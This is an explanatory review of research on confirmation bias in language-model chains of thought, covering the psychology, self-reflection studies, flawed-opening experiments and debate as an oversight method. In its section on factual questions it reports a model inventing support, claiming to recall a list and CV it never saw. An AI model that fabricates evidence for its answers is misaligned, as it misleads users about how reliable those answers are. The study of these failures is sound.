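# Confirmation bias in single-path chain-of-thought reasoning, and whether debate between opposing sides reduces it

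## What do confirmation bias, single-path reasoning and adversarial debate mean?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that unduly favour a belief already held. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s. More recently, researchers have looked for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these models write out a line of reasoning before they answer. A model that settles on an answer early in that reasoning may spend the rest of it supporting that answer. One proposed remedy is adversarial debate, in which two models, or two copies of one model, defend different answers and a judge decides between them.

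### Chain of thought and single-path reasoning

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the model answered immediately, it gave 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with its working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Newer reasoning models don't need such an example because their developers have trained them to write long chains by default.

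Wei and colleagues also had models write the reasoning after the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was then about the same as with no reasoning at all. So on those problems, writing the reasoning first helped the models find the answer and did more than justify one they would have given anyway. The result comes from arithmetic problems and 2022 models, and it leaves open how far the same holds for questions of judgement or general knowledge.

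Single-path reasoning follows one continuous chain, with no independent attempt alongside it. Each new token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far, so an error in the third line becomes part of the input to the fourth. *ParaThinker* (2025) calls it "Tunnel Vision" when a flawed opening commits a model to a line of thought from which it cannot recover. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes long chains that rationalise an early error instead of correcting it. These claims differ because a model can fail to recover simply because it lacks the skill to find another route, without necessarily favouring its earlier reasoning.

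The first answer is either the first candidate answer to appear in the text or the answer the model favours before it starts reasoning, and the two can differ. Reflection is the part of the chain of thought that follows a candidate answer and re-examines it. The commitment boundary is the step after which the model's answer no longer changes, which may come long before the chain ends.

The usual alternative to a single path is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method samples several chains from one model, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and returns the most common final answer. The reasoning in each chain does not affect the vote. With 40 chains per question, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

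*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the right answer can win the vote with only 30% of a model's chains if the other 70% are spread over many different wrong answers. But if 40% of the chains end in the same wrong answer, sampling more chains makes that answer more likely to win. This can happen even when the chains are sampled independently, because they all come from the same model and can share its bias.

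Methods that generate several paths do not always produce independent attempts. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) examined 1,156 blocks of reasoning from a model trained to open several paths within one response, and found that the paths were largely paraphrases of one another. Self-consistency runs its chains separately, but the finding is still a reason to check how different the paths are before counting them.

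### Confirmation bias and its parts

In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) uses the term only for one-sided case-building that people do without realizing it. A lawyer who gathers only the evidence that helps a client does so knowingly, but someone with confirmation bias does much the same while believing that the inquiry is fair. The person may have no stake in the matter, and the belief may be true. Nickerson points out that the bias can also lead people to hold a well-founded belief more strongly than the evidence justifies.

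The term "confirmation bias" covers at least three things, including biased search for evidence. In experiments by Snyder and Swann, people who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert tended to ask questions that an extrovert would answer yes to. Introverts give similar answers to some of these questions, so the replies seem to support the hypothesis whether or not the stranger is an extrovert.

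People can interpret the same evidence differently depending on what they already believe. Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a school test. The group that believed the child came from a wealthy background rated her performance above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor one rated it below.

Beliefs can also persist after contrary evidence. Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them invented scores, and then told them the scores had nothing to do with their performance. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did. The order of evidence alone can have a similar effect. Peterson and DuCharme showed people 60 draws of coloured chips and asked which of two urns they came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the last 30 favoured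 the other by exactly as much, but people still leaned towards the urn favoured by the early draws.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025) carried the idea over to language models in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They write Q for the question, R for the reasoning, A for the answer and B for the model's prior belief, and split the process in two:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

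The first factor is the probability that the model writes this reasoning, and the second is the probability that it draws this answer from it. A prior belief can distort either. It can influence which considerations enter the chain, which is the closest equivalent to biased search in a model without outside sources. It can also influence which answer the model draws from the finished reasoning. Nobody can observe B directly, so Wan and colleagues approximate it by the probability the model gives each answer option when it answers without reasoning. "Belief" in this literature generally means a probability or stated confidence like this, and doesn't imply that the model has an inner life.

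Anchoring is easy to confuse with confirmation bias. It is the pull of a starting value on a later estimate, and it can occur even when the value is arbitrary and nobody believes it. Confirmation bias requires a belief, or at least a favoured hypothesis, and affects how the reasoner handles evidence. If a model guesses 400 because it read an irrelevant 500 in the prompt, it has anchored. If it computes 400 itself and then disregards a line of working that gives 300, confirmation bias is a possible explanation.

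Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user. It moves a model's answer towards someone else's opinion, whereas confirmation bias keeps the answer close to the model's own. One model can show both kinds of tendency. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it, but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. The advice came from a supposed second model, not a user, so the effect only resembles sycophancy. Still, it suggests that a model that sticks to its answer in one setting may not do so in another.

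### Wason's number-rule study

The best-known experiment on confirming evidence is in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule he had in mind. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after each set Wason told them whether it fit. They were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If they were wrong, they could continue, up to a limit of 45 minutes.

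Six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers increase by two, and one announced no rule. By the end, 21 had found the rule, according to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also tested language models on a version of the task.

Wason then classed each triple a student tried as compatible or incompatible with the reasons that student had given. Up to the first announcement, the mean ratio of incompatible to compatible triples was 1.79 among the six students who were right and 0.24 among the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more triples, an average of 8.0 compared with 3.68. For 18 of the 22, the reason they gave for their first triple reappeared as at least part of the rule they announced.

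Individual students' records show the difference. One of the six began with even numbers, tried 6, 4, 2, which did not conform, then moved to irregular triples such as 1, 17, 23, and after nine minutes announced that the rule was ascending numbers. A first-year student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, and announced that one adds two each time. When told this was wrong, she proposed in turn three rules that all amount to equal steps between the numbers: the middle number is the mean of the other two, the differences are equal, and one always adds the same number. She reached the correct rule at her fifth announcement.

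Other students held on to their rules too. More than half of the triples that students tried straight after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students restated a rejected rule in new words without trying any further numbers. Wason likened this to magic, where a believer can always blame a spell's failure on a mistake in the wording.

The contrast between 1.79 and 0.24 arose partly because the task's design linked incompatible tests to success. Wason chose a rule so broad that every triple fitting the usual guesses also fit the rule. Only a triple incompatible with such a guess could show that the guess was too narrow.

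### Klayman and Ha's objection

Klayman and Ha (1987) made this the centre of their criticism in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They call a test positive when it tries a case that the hypothesis predicts will conform, and negative when it tries a case that the hypothesis predicts will not. Wason's students relied heavily on positive tests. But a positive test can fail, and when it fails it refutes the hypothesis. Whether it can fail depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. Suppose the guess is "numbers increasing by two":

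| Correct rule | The guess is | Positive test | Negative test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any increasing numbers | too narrow | 6, 8, 10 conforms, as every such triple will; no refutation is possible | 2, 4, 7 conforms, which refutes the guess |
| Three even numbers | partly overlapping | 1, 3, 5 does not conform, which refutes the guess | 4, 6, 2 conforms, which refutes the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 does not conform, which refutes the guess | 2, 4, 7 does not conform, as no such triple will; no refutation is possible |

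The top row shows Wason's task. In the bottom row, a student who tried only triples that don't fit the guess, as advised, would never learn that the guess was wrong.

Klayman and Ha go on to argue that positive tests are often the better choice. Let p be the share of all cases that have the property in question, and suppose the hypothesis picks out a share of about the same size. The cases it wrongly includes must then equal in number the cases it wrongly leaves out. Write z⁺ for the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis and z⁻ for the chance that a negative test does. The balance gives p·z⁺ = (1 − p)·z⁻, and so

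z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) / p

If one case in ten has a property, and a hypothesis picks out about as many cases as have it, a positive test is nine times as likely to refute the hypothesis as a negative one. To check a theory of who catches a rare disease, for example, it is faster to examine the people the theory picks out than to search for patients among everyone else. The property in Wason's experiment was also rare, but the students' guesses were far too narrow, so this result does not apply to them.

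Given this objection, we can't infer that people were avoiding refutation just because they tried cases that fit their hypothesis. The persistence in Wason's records is still a fault, because restating a rejected rule is a poor response however the person tested it. We should be just as careful about inferring bias from a language model's checks. When a model substitutes its candidate answer into the original equation, it is running a positive test, and a good one, because a wrong answer will usually fail.

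### Telling bias from justified persistence

An unbiased model would also keep its first answer through a long reflection if that answer were correct. The overall rate at which a model keeps its answers is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and then reflect on their answers. The first keeps 68 of its 70 right answers and 22 of its 30 wrong ones, while the second keeps 63 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Both keep 90 answers, but the first keeps 97% of its right answers and only 73% of its wrong ones, so its reflection distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, whereas the second keeps 90% of each. Reflection should therefore be judged by how often a model keeps a wrong first answer and how often it abandons a right one. A remedy has to lower the first rate without raising the second, because a model that drops its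 answer at every challenge would keep no wrong answers but would also abandon every right one.

Even a high rate of kept errors has an innocent explanation, which is that the model cannot see what is wrong. To show bias, an experiment must also establish that contrary evidence gets too little weight, and this needs a standard for how much weight is right. Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b of two, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends a. The revised confidence in b should be

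(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The model's confidence in b should fall, but it should still answer b. A fall to only 75% would mean it had given the advice too little weight, and a fall to 40% would mean it had given the advice too much. The final answer alone would not reveal the first error, because the model would still answer b.

Their experiment also isolates the effect of a prior answer by hiding it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then gave it the supposed advice and asked for a final choice. In half the conditions the second prompt showed the model's first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. The final choice differed from the first in 13.1% of cases when the answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden. The question and the advice were the same, so the gap is due to the display. Some of the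 changes in the 32.5% would have happened without any advice, because the model's choices were partly random. The experiment is stronger evidence of a pull towards a visible earlier answer than of neglect of contrary evidence. The model gave opposing advice too much weight, which suggests the opposite of neglect.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) propose a test that works on questions with no known answer. If a reasoner handles evidence properly, its present belief should not predict the direction of its next change of belief, because someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow already has reason to be more confident today. Formally, if b is the starting belief and Δb is the change, Δb should average zero at every value of b. He and colleagues fit a straight line, Δb = β₁b + β₀ + error, over many questions and use the slope β₁ as the score. If questions that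 start at 0.8 end on average at 0.86, and questions that start at 0.2 end at 0.14, the slope is 0.2. Beliefs in this example move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The score is calculated over a set of questions, so it can't show that any single chain is biased. A model could also get a positive score just by reasoning well if its starting beliefs were underconfident, for example at 70% on questions where it is right 90% of the time. He et al. offer some evidence against this explanation. On forecasting questions, the set-ups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, though the same link did not appear when models predicted which papers a conference would accept. A positive score is stronger evidence of bias when it comes with lower accuracy.

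### Opposing-side debate, peer debate and consultancy

Adversarial debate here means an opposing-side debate, in which each debater is given a different answer to defend and a judge, either a person or a model, decides after reading the exchange. AI safety researchers proposed the format in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. He et al. use a version in which two copies of one model take opposite positions for the benefit of a less informed observer. The debaters are one-sided by design, like Nickerson's lawyer, and the judge weighs the evidence, so any reduction in bias has to appear in the judge's decision.

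Peer debate is a different procedure in which several models answer the question freely, read one another's answers and revise their own. This usually takes a few rounds, and a vote then decides the final answer. No model is assigned to defend an unpopular answer, so if they all begin with the same mistake, they may never argue against it.

Consultancy is a comparison condition for debate between opposing sides. A single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides without hearing an opponent. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right on half the questions. Comparing consultancy with debate, using the same judge and questions, measures the effect of adding an opponent.

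Many studies with "debate" in their titles test peer debate, in which models read one another's answers. Their results can help show whether this improves the models' answers, but not whether an assigned opponent corrects a judge or a chain of thought that has already committed to an answer. Before using any such result, a reader has to check who chose the debaters' answers and who made the final decision.

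Debate may also raise accuracy without reducing bias, for instance by giving a model more chances to find the right answer. A fair test of debate therefore uses a matched budget, in which each method gets the same number of model calls or tokens. Two debaters who speak three times each, followed by one verdict, use seven calls. If calls are matched, this debate should be compared with a vote over seven independent chains.

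## Does a single chain of thought defend its first answer?

Researchers have studied both kinds of first answer. They study the answer a model favours before it reasons by comparing its immediate answer with the reasoning it then writes. They study the first candidate answer in the text by marking each point in the chain where an answer appears and looking at what changes afterwards.

### The answer a model favours before it reasons

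Wan and colleagues, who treat the probabilities of a model's immediate answers as its belief, gave multiple-choice questions to three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. An option can be several tokens long, so they averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens and rescaled the results to sum to one across the options. The strength of the belief comes from the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are:

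H = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

Here n is the number of options. The result is 0 when the model gives one option all the probability and 1 when it gives all options equal probability. Low entropy means a strong belief, whether or not the belief is right. With five options, a model that gives 96% to one and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.14. If it gives the five options 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy is 0.88.

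Each model then wrote out its reasoning and answered again. A belief can interfere when the model writes its reasoning or when it chooses an answer from that reasoning. To separate these two stages, Wan and colleagues had four larger models read the reasoning and vote on which answer it supported. If the vote matches the model's immediate answer, the reasoning has supported the original belief. If the model's final answer differs from the vote, the model has not followed its own reasoning.

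The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When the model's belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter and more often supported its original answer. More of the text explained the supported answer, and less gave reasons against the other options.

Easy questions could produce all of this without any bias, since a model that knows the answer has little need to discuss the alternatives. Cases where the model was confidently wrong are more informative, and strong beliefs tended to survive the reasoning there too. As the model's initial preference for a wrong option grew, its final accuracy fell steadily, but its answers still matched its reasoning about as often. Most of the added errors therefore arose while the model was writing the reasoning, and checking only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would miss them.

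The second stage shows weaker evidence of the same effect. Reasoning that was relevant and stated a clear conclusion did more to move the model towards the answer it supported when the model's prior beliefs were weak, but these qualities mattered less when its beliefs were strong. This suggests that a model with strong beliefs relied more on them than on what it had just written.

These results are all correlations, because Wan and colleagues did not change a model's belief and observe the effect on its reasoning. They also averaged questions into groups before computing the correlations, which removes noise but usually makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. None of the three models had the training that makes newer reasoning models write long chains of thought and re-examine their answers.

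### What reflection changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied models that do have this training. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of maths problems, and used another language model to mark every line that gave an answer to the problem. People checked a sample of 426 of these answers and accepted 94%.

Kang and colleagues classified each reflection in a chain of thought by comparing the candidate answer before it with the one after it. They called a reflection confirmatory if both answers were right or both were the same wrong answer, and corrective if the answer changed from wrong to right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

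The 90% figure is weak evidence of bias because most of the first answers were right. It also counts each reflection separately, so a chain that states the right answer nine times adds eight confirmations to the total. On Math500, the easiest of the five sets, the model Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidate answers per chain, and its first answer was right 94% of the time.

A better measure is how often reflection repaired a wrong first answer. Kang and colleagues do not report this rate, but their accuracy figures give an estimate of it:

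net repair rate = (final accuracy − first-answer accuracy) / (100 − first-answer accuracy)

Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 84.7%, so its net repair rate was 3.5 / 18.8, or 19%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.1%, so its rate was 2.8 / 37.7, or 7%. The other six models fall between these two. The true share of wrong first answers that were corrected is somewhat higher, because the net rate subtracts right answers that reflection made wrong. Still, the large majority of wrong first answers appear to have gone uncorrected.

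Reflection after the first candidate answer did improve accuracy somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced a candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On Math500, its error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%.

Training seems to improve a model's first answer much more than its reflection on that answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. First-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in the other, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Kang and colleagues also trained two other models on example chains, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all. A larger share did not make the models better at correcting themselves. The chance that a right answer would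 follow a wrong one stayed at about 5% in one model and 4% in the other.

Much of the confirming text seems to make no difference to the answer. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, studied re-checks that merely affirm earlier work, often straight after a correct step. The models tended to give the opening word of these re-checks, such as "Wait", a lower probability than in other reflections. Blocking the word whenever its probability was low shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with almost no change in accuracy. If those re-checks had often corrected wrong answers, removing them should have noticeably reduced accuracy.

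### Chains that begin with an error

A model may keep a wrong first answer because it can't solve the problem, so researchers have also looked at problems that a model solves only some of the time. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains for each of 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition. They excluded problems that a model always got right or always got wrong. They then cut each remaining chain at the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, and had the model answer from only the text before that word.

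For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was 40% lower on average when the opening of its reasoning led to a wrong answer. The correlation between getting this early answer right and getting the final answer right was 0.60. Some of this must come from difficulty, since both answers are more likely to be wrong on a hard problem. But when Liao and colleagues grouped the problems by how often the model solved them, accuracy still fell by 33% in the easiest group and 43% in the hardest, so differences between the groups can't explain the whole effect.

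In a second experiment, they changed the opening themselves. They took the summary from the end of a correct chain, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and put the rest at the start of a new chain. In one version, they left the working unchanged. In the other, they changed the right answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared, so 204 might become 205. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively".

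| Model | Final accuracy, correct opening | Final accuracy, altered opening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The rest of the working was intact, so it still contained evidence against the altered number. The change also prompted little extra checking. The DeepSeek model wrote about 1,120 tokens after the altered opening and about 946 after the correct one.

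Part of the gap exists because the correct opening helps, and Liao and colleagues did not test the models without an opening. Kang and colleagues did. In their tests, the DeepSeek model scored 52.1% on the 2024 exam and 35.4% on the 2025 exam, and Qwen3-8B scored 82.1% and 70.8%. Both models scored lower with the altered opening, so the wrong number probably reduced their accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the two teams may not have used the same problems or settings.

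This experiment shows that an early error can persist, but the cause may not be confirmation bias, because the models had not worked out the altered number themselves and had no prior belief in it. They may have anchored on it or treated the preceding text as reliable.

The size of the effect also depends on the error. Liao and colleagues tested eight open reasoning models on LaBoR, a benchmark they built that pairs questions with faulty first steps. Performance fell by at most 11.4%, far less than the 66 points the DeepSeek model lost in the experiment above.

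### Invented support for remembered facts

A model can work through a maths problem again, but when asked a factual question, such as when someone received an award, it can only reason from what it remembers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without a search tool in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, which they later revised and extended. They varied how long each model reasoned and told most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

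Some reasoning did help. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 answered 20.1% correctly with almost no reasoning and 41.4% at the "low" effort setting. Reasoning for longer than that did not consistently help most models, and several gave more wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

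Zhao and colleagues read the model's reasoning to see how this happened. One question asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AI society AAAI. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, then wrote that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2008 and 2004 before 2005. It wrote that it remembered a list of fellows with his name under 2005, and that his CV probably gave the same year, though it had no access to the list or the CV. It answered 2005, but the correct year was 1993.

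Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, and the invented support for 2005 fits the description. But the model settled on 2005 from among several early candidates, and it was not the first guess. A test that checked only whether the model kept its first guess would have missed the problem.

In another chain, the model neglected contrary evidence more clearly. It had to name the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. The model assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024, chose a game from 2014 and repeatedly confirmed that its villain was "The Ark". It also wrote that *Borderlands 2* had come out in 2012, ten years before 2022, but it dismissed this lead because it conflicted with the assumed date, and went back to 2024. The right answer was Handsome Jack, the villain of *Borderlands 2*.

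These are selected examples, and Zhao and colleagues do not count how many chains invent support in this way. More broadly, they measure where gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appears in its reasoning. On SimpleQA, it appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when the model reasons for longer.

That conclusion does not follow, because a longer chain lowers the percentage by itself. The model's high-effort chains were more than eight times as long. Suppose a low-effort chain has 200 tokens and a high-effort chain has 1,600:

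- At low effort, the wrong answer appears at 0.457 × 200, or about token 91.
- At high effort, it appears at 0.172 × 1,600, or about token 275.

Measured in tokens, the answer appears about three times as late in the high-effort chains as in the low-effort ones. It would appear earlier only if the high-effort chains were less than about 2.7 times as long (45.7 / 17.2). The calculation is rough because it applies average positions to chains of a single length, and because the model got different questions wrong at each setting.

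In this example, the high-effort chain has 1,400 more tokens, and about 1,200 of them come after the wrong answer first appears. Their position alone doesn't show whether they test the answer or support it. The answer's first appearance doesn't mark the commitment boundary either, because the model could still have changed its mind.

Some of these errors would remain even if the model's reflection were perfectly fair, because reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model never learned. But a fair reasoner should have stayed unsure in those cases, whereas gpt-oss-20b often became confident enough to answer.

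### Evidence against an earlier answer

Unlike the experiments so far, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) sets out exactly how a model should respond to each new piece of evidence. It uses generated puzzles about invented things. A model might learn that a Kitylu is a kind of tool and that tools are generally made of titanium, and later that the Kitylu is an exception. After each new fact, the model says whether a conclusion holds, answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". The rules of the puzzle fix the right answer at every turn, and the invented words prevent the model from relying on what it already knows.

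Sadhu and colleagues ran 900 of these conversations with nine models, one of them in two modes. The conversations used two types of puzzle: default reasoning, which uses chains of general rules with exceptions, and inheritance, which passes properties down through a hierarchy of categories. For turns where the model had just answered "yes", they measured the bias gap, which is the difference between its accuracy when the next fact supported that answer and its accuracy when the next fact undermined it.

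| Model | Bias gap, default reasoning | Bias gap, inheritance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.935 | 0.246 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary mode | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.007 | 0.307 |

On default reasoning, GPT-5.1 was right 97.0% of the time after a supporting fact and 3.5% of the time after an undermining one. Across all the models, Sadhu and colleagues found a statistically significant bias in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and puzzle type they could test. The count doesn't measure how large the bias was, and it includes Qwen3-32B's gap of 0.008 in thinking mode.

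Gemma-4-MoE on default reasoning was one of the two exceptions. In these puzzles, the model first answered whether the conclusion held and then whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened it. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the two questions, Gemma-4-MoE's gap rose from −0.007 to 0.259. Of the six models they retested this way, the gap grew in five and barely changed in the sixth, so the original order had been hiding some of the bias.

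Qwen3-32B can run with or without extended reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. In ordinary mode, it was right after 97.6% of supporting facts and 30.7% of undermining ones. In thinking mode, it was right after 88.1% and 87.3%. Extended reasoning removed nearly all of the bias in this model, so a long chain of thought does not always entrench an earlier answer. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 66.8 percentage points between supporting and undermining facts on the same puzzles.

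GPT-5-mini correctly described 95.4% of the undermining facts as weakening the conclusion, but judged the conclusion itself correctly only 20.3% of the time. It may have not used the evidence in its answer, or it may have rated the conclusion as weaker but still likely. However, when the right answer changed over a series of facts, the model ended on its original, now wrong, answer in only 2.0% of cases.

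The bias gap doesn't separate confirmation bias from a tendency to say "yes". The right answer is "yes" after a supporting fact and generally isn't after an undermining one, so a model that simply tends to say "yes" would show the same gap. The obvious check is to look at turns where a model has said "no" and then receives evidence for "yes", but Sadhu and colleagues leave those turns out of their analysis.

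Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving one model reasoning that another had written, in cases where that reasoning supported a different option from the one the first model favoured. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's reasoning in 77.6% of cases when its own belief was weak, but in 50.0% when its belief was strong. When Mistral-7B was given OLMo2-7B's reasoning, the figures were 83.3% and 51.0%. A general preference for "yes" can't explain this difference. But a model may sometimes have been right to resist, since the other model's reasoning could be wrong.

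### Where the effect is strong and where it is weak

Wan and colleagues argue that prior beliefs do the most damage on commonsense questions, which leave room for interpretation, and the least in maths. Mistral-7B fits this pattern. With a chain of thought, its accuracy fell from 0.711 to 0.690 on CommonsenseQA but rose from 0.217 to 0.343 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

Mistral-7B's weak initial performance on AQuA could also explain the contrast. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 0.2, and the model's immediate answers scored barely higher. It had little initial knowledge that could bias its reasoning, and almost any useful working could help. The other two models improved on CommonsenseQA when they reasoned, OLMo2-7B from 0.623 to 0.766 and Llama3-8B from 0.705 to 0.742. Wan and colleagues attribute this to those models' weaker beliefs, which would mean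 the effect depends on the model as well as the task.

Wan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing models on the same questions with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. If bias enters when a model selects facts from memory, supplying the facts should make reasoning more useful. With the facts supplied, the gain from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B. This is limited support, because with only 229 questions, one point is about two questions.

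Maths problems also differ among themselves. The net repair rate, worked out separately for each of the problem sets that Kang and colleagues used, varies widely:

| Problem set | First answers right, range over eight models | Net repair rate, range over eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math500 | 84.4% to 95.2% | 29% to 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 59.0% to 78.4% | 12% to 28% |
| AMC | 76.4% to 96.4% | −29% to 18% |
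| AIME 2025 | 33.1% to 85.8% | 2% to 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 52.5% to 89.6% | −3% to 9% |

A negative rate means that reflection changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. The AMC figures are unstable because some models gave very few wrong first answers there, so a handful of chains can change the rate a lot. The Math500 rates may be somewhat too high. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the chain would seem to have corrected an error it never made, and such mistakes distort the rate most where real errors are rare.

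Even allowing for that, models corrected far more of their errors on Math500 than on the AIME problems, most likely because they could more often carry out a check that exposed the mistake. On an easier problem, a model can substitute its answer back into an equation or solve the problem a second way. Checking an answer to a competition problem may be as hard as solving it, and a model that repeats its first error during the check will seem to confirm the answer.

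A model may have no independent way to check a fact it recalls. When gpt-oss-20b tried to confirm the year of Mylopoulos's award, its only source was the memory that had produced the wrong year.

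## Why would a chain lock on to an early answer?

An early answer could persist for at least three reasons. Each step depends on the text before it, so an early error may carry forward. The model may also settle on an answer before or soon after it starts writing, so the rest of the text only justifies it. Or the model may lack the knowledge to find a better answer, even with an unbiased search.

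These explanations make different predictions. Changing the earlier text should change the answer if that text caused the lock-in, but should make little difference if the model chose the answer in advance. If the model lacks a fact, only outside information will help. More than one explanation can apply to the same chain.

### Errors carried forward in the text

*ParaThinker* tests whether a model can recover from its own mistakes. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, attempt each 2024 AIME problem several times and kept the attempts that ended in a wrong answer. They took the first 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 tokens of these attempts, had the model continue from each opening 16 times, and averaged the accuracy. Accuracy fell as the flawed opening got longer, which the researchers take as proof that the model cannot recover.

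That is more than the result shows. The test uses only openings of chains that failed, so accuracy would fall for any reasoner whose early steps affect its chance of success. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. After 1,600 tokens, half its chains have taken a promising approach that succeeds 80% of the time, and half have taken a poor one that succeeds 20% of the time. Among the chains that fail, 20% took the promising approach and 80% the poor one. Continuing from the openings of failed chains then gives an accuracy of

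0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

Accuracy drops from 50% to 32%, so early text matters, but the model can still recover from either opening. If the openings had made recovery impossible, accuracy would have been zero.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this effect by starting DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-14B on AIME 2024 problems from short, flawed openings. The performance gap was 19.88 points, but it narrowed to 7.81 points when the model could also read from parallel chains as it worked. This fits the idea that the text itself keeps the model from abandoning an error, since adding different text weakened the effect.

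Training can also weaken a chain's dependence on its earlier text. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell with longer flawed openings in every model tested, but much more slowly in models trained to continue from the openings of failed attempts. A comparison model with similar overall accuracy declined faster than even the base model, so general ability doesn't explain the difference. The models trained on failed openings also gained slightly less from correct ones, so they seem to have learned to rely less on any opening. This dependence is therefore partly learned, and its strength can vary between models that all write one token at a time.

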